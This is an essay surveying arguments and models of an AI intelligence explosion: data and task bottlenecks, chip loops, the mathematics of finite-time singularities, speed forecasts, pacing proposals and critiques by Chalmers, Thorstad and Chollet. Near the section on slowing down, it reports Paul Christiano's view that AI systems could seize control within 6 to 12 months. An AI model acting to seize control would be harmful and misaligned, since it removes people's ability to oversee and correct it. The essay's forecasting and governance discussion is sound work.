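AI models have learned mostly from what people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

This shortage does not apply to tasks that can be checked automatically. A company can give a model a programming problem with a set of tests, let it try thousands of times, and reward the attempts that pass. Nobody has to write a solution, and the model can find methods that no person has shown it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the publication Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing games and learning from the results.

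Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training recipe, run it and measure whether the model improved. In biology, checking a result may require slow, expensive laboratory work. Even within AI research, no quick test can show whether a research direction deserves a year of effort. Data on such judgements is scarce, which could delay the full automation of research and therefore the start of an intelligence explosion.

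Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that once an explosion has begun, a lack of data will slow it but not stop it from accelerating. Having too little data is less serious than two other shortages, because more efficient algorithms need less data or compute to reach the same ability, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

One limit is a shortage of training examples better than those people can produce. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual. This should be possible, because checking a hard answer is often easier than finding it, but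 it will use scarce compute.

Training data about new techniques would also be scarce. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, not just the original paper. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, none of that material will exist yet. AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, so it could be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours.

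Forethought expects these handicaps to slow every round of improvement by about the same proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks instead, and progress would still accelerate. The argument works only if the proportion stays constant. If answers become harder to check as research goes further beyond what people understand, the handicaps could slow each step more than the last.

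Estimates of r based on past progress are also too optimistic about future progress if much of the past progress came from improvements in data that can't be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Companies can filter bad text out of the internet only once, and can copy human experts only until AI is as good as they are. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

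An AI that was superhuman at AI research might still not know how to do most other jobs. Forethought argues that methods of learning transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method of learning worked for both. An AI that learned as efficiently as humans do could get about 300 years of experience from recordings of a thousand people doing a job for four months. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, because their private knowledge often gives them an advantage over competitors.

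### The work left to people

When AI can do most of a job, the remaining part limits how fast the whole job gets done. If AI could do nine of ten equally large research tasks instantly and for free, the staff could all move to the tenth and get at most ten times as much research done. They could exceed that limit only if extra work on the other nine tasks partly made up for a shortage of the tenth. Better-designed experiments might do this, for example, if their results took people less time to interpret.

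Tadepalli builds a model of AI research around this problem. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. The table applies the model to a company with 1,000 human researchers. Research capacity is the number of human researchers who could do the same amount of work without AI. The last column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption about how far research tasks can make up for one another.

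| Share of tasks AI can do | Researchers' worth of AI labour | Research capacity if tasks can't make up for one another | Research capacity if they partly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| 99% | 90,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |

Raising the share of tasks AI does from 90% to 99% adds nothing by itself, because the company only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Ten times as much AI labour adds nothing if tasks can't make up for one another, but a good deal if they partly can. The company needs both improvements to get the full benefit. If AI stays at 90% of tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above 10 times the human level in the first case, or about 370 times in the second.

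For progress to keep accelerating in this model, every doubling of the total research ever done must at least double both efficiency and the ceiling that human work sets on research capacity. Efficiency barely meets this condition, at 1.07 doublings. The ceiling doubles an estimated 3.45 times, which is about an 11-fold rise.

Tadepalli based the higher figure on METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people, given how the lengths of METR's tasks vary. He counted only the 46% of growth in time horizons that he attributed to software, because a software explosion would happen without the growth in training compute that produced the rest.

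Both estimates are very uncertain, which is why only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations met both conditions. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency improved too slowly. The reverse happened in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most. No simulation with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24%. AI companies could probably supply much of the missing information, since they know what their models cost to run.

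The estimate for capability may be too high, because the length of a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A good researcher may need only minutes to see that an idea isn't worth testing, yet this could be among the last things AI learns to do. But the model may understate the effect of AI that surpasses the best human researchers, since it treats better judgement as just a larger amount of ordinary work. It also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% figure doesn't account for what may be the most serious bottleneck.

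### Designing and making more chips

AI could relieve a shortage of chips by helping to supply them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps to make more of them. In both loops, the chips then run more AI.

Improving chips and making more of them are both slower than the loop in which AI improves its own software. Better chips should take less time than a large increase in their number, because existing factories can often produce a new design. Making many more chips requires new factories and the specialised machines inside them, and running those chips requires more data centres and electricity.

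According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The number of AI researchers that a company can run could grow much faster. But if experiments and researchers had to increase in fixed proportions, a company whose computing capacity grew at the world rate could expand its research effort only 3.3-fold a year, however many AI researchers it had. Steady growth in computing capacity can support fast progress without making it accelerate, so the hardware loops could drive an explosion only if better AI made the chip supply grow faster and faster.

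Money and politics could slow this growth before AI has much effect on it. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they pay for their chips largely with outside investment, so their plans depend on what investors expect. Electricity could also run short. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, and the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Better AI could make it faster to design a chip or plan a building, but it wouldn't necessarily make people more willing to have a data centre nearby.

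## How fast the improvement could go

Even a company with all the chips, data and staff it needs takes time to turn one AI system into a better one. The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how short that time can get and on how much each new system improves on the last.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, gave a simple example of the speed-up in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

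2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

After four years the computers are infinitely fast. Yudkowsky's sum of 18, 9 and 4.5 months works the same way.

The example ignores that chips get harder to improve and take time to make. The infinity, though, comes from letting the waits shrink without limit.

### Why a fixed loop never reaches infinity

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation of this form:

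dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the ability or efficiency of AI, k is a constant, and p is the exponent written earlier as 1 + λ − β. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if p is 2, k is 1, A starts at 1 and time t is in years, then A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, 8 after ten and a half months, and infinity after twelve months.

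Some other equations give faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. One is dA/dt = A log A, which could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

All these equations assume that each improvement helps immediately. In practice, a model has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. In AI development, the steps can last months.

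When the steps are taken into account, A stays finite. If the rule from the example holds but improvements take effect only once a year, A rises by A² each year, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is a three-million-fold increase in five years, but it isn't infinite, because any stretch of time contains a limited number of loops and each loop adds a finite amount. A steeper rule gives larger numbers, but they are finite for the same reason.

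To reach infinity by a given date, AI would have to go around the loop infinitely many times before then. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. Solomonoff's waits shrink fast enough, but not all shrinking waits do. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, then a hundred generations take about five years and a million take about 14. But the total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations could not be completed by any date.

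Ord proves that a finite-time singularity happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains from each generation add up to more than any finite amount.

The gains don't have to grow. Adding 1 to A in each generation is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. But no gain is large enough to make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

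This theorem is about infinity, so we can learn little from it about speed. Suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only just short enough for a singularity, and that the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The process reaches its singularity after about a hundred years, and AI takes almost nine years to become ten times as good as it was at the start. The yearly loop has no singularity, yet it multiplies A by three million in five years. A proof that AI can't reach infinity is therefore no reason to expect slow progress.

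### A floor on generation time

Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. The table takes Solomonoff's series and adds a floor, a minimum time for each doubling of speed.

| Doublings | Total increase in speed | Months taken with no floor | With a one-month floor | With a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46.5 | 46.5 | 48 |
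| 10 | 1,024-fold | Just under 48 | 51.5 | 63 |
| 20 | About a million-fold | Just under 48 | 61.5 | 93 |
| 30 | About a billion-fold | Just under 48 | 71.5 | 123 |

For the first few doublings, a floor on the doubling time makes little or no difference. After that, it keeps growth from becoming infinite, but growth is still very fast, at 4,096-fold a year with a one-month floor and 16-fold a year with a three-month floor.

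Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. At first, human researchers set the pace and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches the limits of its ability. This sequence assumes that each generation improves AI by the same proportion. If each generation instead added the same amount, growth in the machine-speed phase would be linear.

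Nobody could tell from growth figures alone how long a phase of rising growth would last. Ord imagines an index of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the index would still be finite at every date, although it looks like the approach to a singularity. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed could likewise reflect either the start of a long acceleration or a single speed-up that goes no further. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter and by how much.

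### What sets generation time today

AI improves through several loops at once, some much longer than others. A model can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. A better recipe for the first stage of training takes months to develop and use. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord doubts that the shortest loops alone could drive an explosion, because a model that only rewrites its scaffold will soon run out of improvements.

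The training run, which can take three months or more, is the hardest step to speed up, and much of the other work has to come before or after it. Suppose a generation of AI takes six months, with two for research, three for the main training run, and one for later training and safety tests. If AI did the research instantly, it would still take four months, so progress would be only 1.5 times as fast unless each generation brought a bigger improvement.

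Companies can shorten the wait in two ways. They can train more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner, though they can't also use the same efficiency gain to make the model more capable. They can also keep training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go.

A company's own researchers can use a new model before the public does, so the loop doesn't have to wait for a public release. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The time between public releases is therefore a poor measure of generation time.

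### Estimates of the speed

Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes or days, a small fraction of the time one of today's training runs takes. It would therefore need a method for making AI vastly more capable with very little retraining, and nobody has shown that one exists. His moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which leaves time for several generations of AI, and his slow takeoff leaves time for many more.

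Long training runs also complicate Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress could become ten times faster in 17 months. By the end of that period, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. If each generation still took three months, it would have to improve the software about 64-fold.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made one of the most thorough estimates. Assuming that AI had fully automated AI research and that only software improved after that, they gave a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means what AI companies have recently achieved in a year with better software and more chips combined.

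Davidson and Houlden's result depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran many simulations with different values for each. The limits are the most speculative input, because they are based largely on guesses people made in interviews.

A three-month generation time is compatible with much of this range. Three years of progress in one year would require nine months' worth of progress, at the recent rate, from each of four generations. Ten years of progress in one year would require two and a half years' worth from each, which is much harder but not obviously impossible. Ten years of progress in a month would require much shorter generations.

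*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. In the group's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would last about a year and a half. They also expected it to take longer if companies added chips and staff more slowly, before allowing for any help from AI.

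The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a computer simulation, which the group now also uses. Until recently, the simulation applied software improvements without allowing time to retrain the AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the leading company's training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation.

Halstead adjusted the simulation's results by hand to account for the omissions he thought mattered most. He guessed at limits on the length of the takeoff, meaning the time from the automation of coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, because some research steps must happen one after another. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in most runs, because the simulation ignores AI's help in designing and making chips.

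In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report on Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

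A METR researcher built a smaller model because the original was so sensitive to its assumptions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the original model's 33 inputs could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Partly because of this sensitivity, the AI Futures Project now relies more on how much AI speeds up programmers.

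The smaller model has eight inputs and deliberately cautious assumptions. It doesn't include full automation of coding, or AI with a superhuman ability to choose good experiments. METR found that AI would still do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median simulation. In most simulations, AI became between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. That averages roughly 2- to 6-fold a year over nine years, compared with about threefold a year for recent growth in algorithmic efficiency. So in the slower simulations, efficiency grows no faster on average than it does today, even though AI does nearly all the research.

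The uncertainty about r and the shortage of chips for experiments are the best reasons to expect an explosion to take years rather than months. It would take months only if r is well above 1 and AI researchers get around the shortage. Training time is a weaker constraint. It makes an explosion within days very unlikely, but it would still allow several years of progress in one year.

### Slowing down on purpose

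These estimates describe how fast AI could improve if nobody slowed it down. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

Pacing means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a pause, which he thinks could leave the world worse off when development resumed. Pacing would let governments choose a speed that their institutions could handle. But Leicht complains that it is easy to support and hard to carry out because nobody knows what it would involve in practice.

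The most direct method is to limit how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, which Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider. Ord mentions monthly limits and compulsory pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15 points a year, so a limit of one point a month would hold progress slightly below that pace.

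Such a limit would be hard to enforce. A company can't be sure how capable a model is until after training it, and by then it may already have broken the limit. Benchmarks can also miss important abilities, and companies would have a reason to make their models score badly. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow down every company except one it favoured.

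Other proposals limit what goes into research instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the reports, and then use less of that power to make AI more capable. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make it safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

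A government could also make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. If each generation of models took one month and doubled AI's research ability, a three-month wait would stretch each generation to four months, and research ability would grow 8-fold a year instead of 4,096-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the older model would keep working during the wait and could prepare a larger improvement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even this rule would need audits of computing power, since a company could otherwise break it using unmonitored chips.

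AI companies can do more safety research without slowing AI down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra compute for safety either from capability research, which delays more powerful AI, or from customers, which doesn't. In a case where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. The best of the tested plans that also cut capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the model allows only limited delays, so it can't show what a long slowdown would achieve.

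The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival country would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power will be used to run the researchers as well as the experiments, so a country that slowed down could speed up again if it had to. The advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and might steal American companies' algorithms.

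Some researchers now want to pause AI development, including Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months, and wants the pause to last until AI is much safer.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they may slow down, but they haven't promised to. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside both companies, where many employees doubt that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and the company says its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic says that it "may slow down or hold back even when it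 costs us", and that it delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't slow the feedback loop, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. It could speed up research by freeing chips that would have served customers. Delaying training would slow the loop, because the company's own researchers would also get the next model later.

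## How far the improvement could go

An intelligence explosion could be fast and still stop well short of superintelligence. If a company's AI researchers found a way to run on a thousandth of the chips, the company could run a thousand times as many of them, but each would be no cleverer than before. To produce AI that far surpasses the best humans, these AIs would have to design something cleverer than themselves.

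### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any group of people. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It could understand things no person ever would, just as people can follow arguments that a chimpanzee never could.

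Most models of the feedback loop track efficiency, so they cover only the speed and number of AI systems. Ord points out that nobody using these models has yet modelled growth in intelligence itself.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines a series of machines, each of which needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Because each machine thinks faster than the last, ten generations fit into just under four years. The tenth successor is about a thousand times as fast as the first machine but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers thinks a large gain in speed with a limited gain in intelligence would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

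More AI systems doing research can also produce cleverer AI systems. Human researchers are no brighter than they were ten years ago, yet they have made AI far more capable, partly because there are more of them and they have more chips. A company can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. How far this could go depends on whether cleverer AI is better at designing AI.

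### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues in three steps that AI will reach superintelligence: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, AI will then surpass the most intelligent human, and this smarter AI will lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

For the first step, he argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests engineers could do it faster.

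The second step depends on building the AI with what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning fits this description, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the model for longer. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't produce a more intelligent brain either.

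The third step depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% would be enough. At three months per generation, that would take about 12 years. Gains of 50% would take 12 generations, or three years. So even if the thesis is true, superintelligence could arrive slowly.

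Chalmers names three kinds of obstacle:

- Structural obstacles would prevent the process from continuing. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain might be smaller than the last.
- Correlation obstacles would make the result less useful. AI might become much better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace.
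- Manifestation obstacles would stop people or AI from using abilities they have. A war could interrupt the work, resources could run out, or people could decide not to go on.

He considers diminishing gains the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks a decision to stop is the most likely obstacle overall. Proposals to pace or pause AI development are attempts to create that kind of obstacle.

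Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes this example on several grounds. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later gains. Turing's computers also couldn't design anything. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines, and the gap between his design ability and an average person's may have been enormous.

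These criticisms leave the thesis without support, but they don't show that it is false. The estimates of r and of the productivity gained from each point of AI capability are better evidence than Turing, but they too cover only a limited range of ability. Ord shows that returns measured over such a range can't prove whether growth will continue beyond it.

### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

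Calling one system "10% more intelligent" than another has no clear meaning without a scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricts it to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Ord divides the difficulty into two parts. The first is that researchers don't agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent, because they don't agree on what to measure. Most benchmarks measure what a system can do, but François Chollet, an AI researcher, has proposed measuring how efficiently it learns. By that measure, a program that plays chess fairly well after a thousand games might rank above one that plays brilliantly after a billion.

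Even if everyone agreed on the ranking, they would still need a scale to measure how far apart the systems are. Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, so if a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing. At least for chess and Go, though, the gains look linear only because of the rating scale.

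Thorstad has a stronger argument against treating hardware as a measure of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

Some scales, such as Ord's example of the average time between failures, can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The table assumes an AI does one task an hour.

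| Tasks done correctly | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks |
| 100% | Infinite |

If the AI stopped making mistakes in June, the left-hand column would reach 100% that month, while a graph of the right-hand column would go to infinity. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the sort of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

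The strength of the feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the capability gained from better algorithms by the research productivity gained from each unit of capability. If the units were half as large, the same improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many units, each adding half as much productivity, and the product would be the same. Researchers can therefore measure the loop's strength without agreeing on what intelligence is. However, the result shows only how much better AI is getting at AI research.

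### Superb at AI research, ordinary elsewhere

AI could become superhuman at AI research while improving much more slowly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value. Only the narrow capabilities contribute to further self-improvement, so an AI could design its successor even if it were bad at running a hospital.

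The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has one extra term, which measures how quickly algorithms lose their effect on broad capabilities as they improve. For example, if the total feedback on algorithms is 1.2, above the threshold of 1, algorithms improve at a rising rate. But if each 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. Broad capabilities then keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

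AI's abilities are already uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that, within AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, such as making a program run faster. The same models usually fail at complex debugging.

The best reason to expect broad capabilities to catch up is that a designer doesn't need every ability it gives to its designs. The people who built AlphaZero couldn't have beaten it at chess. Chalmers argues that AI good only at design could still create systems good at other things. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Both changes would help in almost every field.

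Design ability may not be enough for tasks where nobody can check results automatically. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI excel at them. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

### Where the improvement would stop

Physics sets the ultimate limit, because an AI can use only so much energy and matter. Ord notes that the solar system has just one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Human intelligence is probably far below this limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a data centre can fill several buildings and use millions of times as much power. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum.

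Hardware imposes a tighter limit. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Other kinds of computers might go much further than silicon chips, but people or AI would have to invent and manufacture them. In a software intelligence explosion the limit is tighter still, because AI could do only as much as the best possible software allows on existing chips.

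Nobody knows how good that software could be. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's full speed, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may continue to do so. Ord warns that even the best possible neural network, the kind of model companies train today, might be far less intelligent than some other design running on the same hardware.

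A lack of training data could keep AI from learning skills that people rarely write down. An AI might then be extremely intelligent and still lack the practical knowledge of an experienced nurse or mechanic.

Even a perfect reasoner couldn't solve some problems. Small errors in measuring a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow until long-range forecasts become useless. A perfect chess player with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent opponent with a full set of pieces. A perfect reasoner would also have to do experiments to learn new facts about the world. These limits wouldn't stop AI from far surpassing people, but they would restrict what it could do with its advantage.

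Improvement might also stop well below all these ceilings. The first AI to improve itself could have a flaw that its successors inherit, or the systems could become too complicated for their designers to improve. Ord therefore doubts that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

Thorstad mainly argues that supporters of the idea have not justified their assumptions about growth. He uses an illustration from Bostrom's book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite in 18. He compares such projections with a well-known 1960 forecast that world population, which had been growing faster and faster, would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. Population growth has since slowed, and the population today is a little over eight billion.

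He also gives figures on how quickly research can get harder. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that giving the work to AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

This is a strong case against unlimited growth, but a weaker one against a burst that stops somewhere above human ability. Recent models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and some values of r still lead to acceleration. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to modest advances. He rejects a version of the idea that requires machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An explosion that packed five years of AI progress into one would not need to go nearly that far. The forecast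 of infinite population was also wrong, but population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals

Chollet made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He also argues that most human intelligence is stored in civilization and that people's environment, not their brains, now limits them, so a better brain alone would achieve little. The website Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep increasing linearly, as he thinks science does.

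There is good evidence that culture matters this much. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools. They note that human intelligence has not changed much, yet people can now fly and cure infections that used to kill them.

Chollet mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. Responding to the claim that no intelligence is fully general, a commenter in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an AI only has to outperform people in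 this universe, not succeed in every imaginable one.

Chollet's argument is strongest against a brilliant machine that starts with nothing, but language models learn from much of what civilization has written down and can use its software. Thousands of copies can also build on one another's work, as people do. His comparison with science is less reassuring than it seems, because discoveries in AI can add to the number of AI researchers. His point about the environment still holds, because more thinking cannot replace a slow experiment.

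Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also believe that intelligence is social, but they do expect an intelligence explosion, though not one in which a single machine improves itself until it is godlike. They argue that intelligence has always grown when individuals formed larger groups. Among primates it increased with the size of the social group, and language later let people build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that the accounts helped to run.

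Evans and colleagues' evidence about AI comes from experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While working through hard problems, the models produced something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view, although their developers hadn't trained them to do this. When the researchers encouraged this behaviour, the models became more accurate. In related work, models that developers rewarded only for correct reasoning began to debate in this way more often without further prompting. Evans and colleagues conclude that AI will grow "like a city", as billions of people work with even more AI agents, and that designing good institutions for them matters as much as designing the agents.

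This is a good objection to the picture of a lone machine, but not to an intelligence explosion in general. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is a society of minds, and the growth equations use the number of researchers without requiring them to form a single mind. A society of AI agents could also improve very quickly. Earlier societies grew slowly because people take decades to raise and educate, while a company can copy an AI agent in moments.

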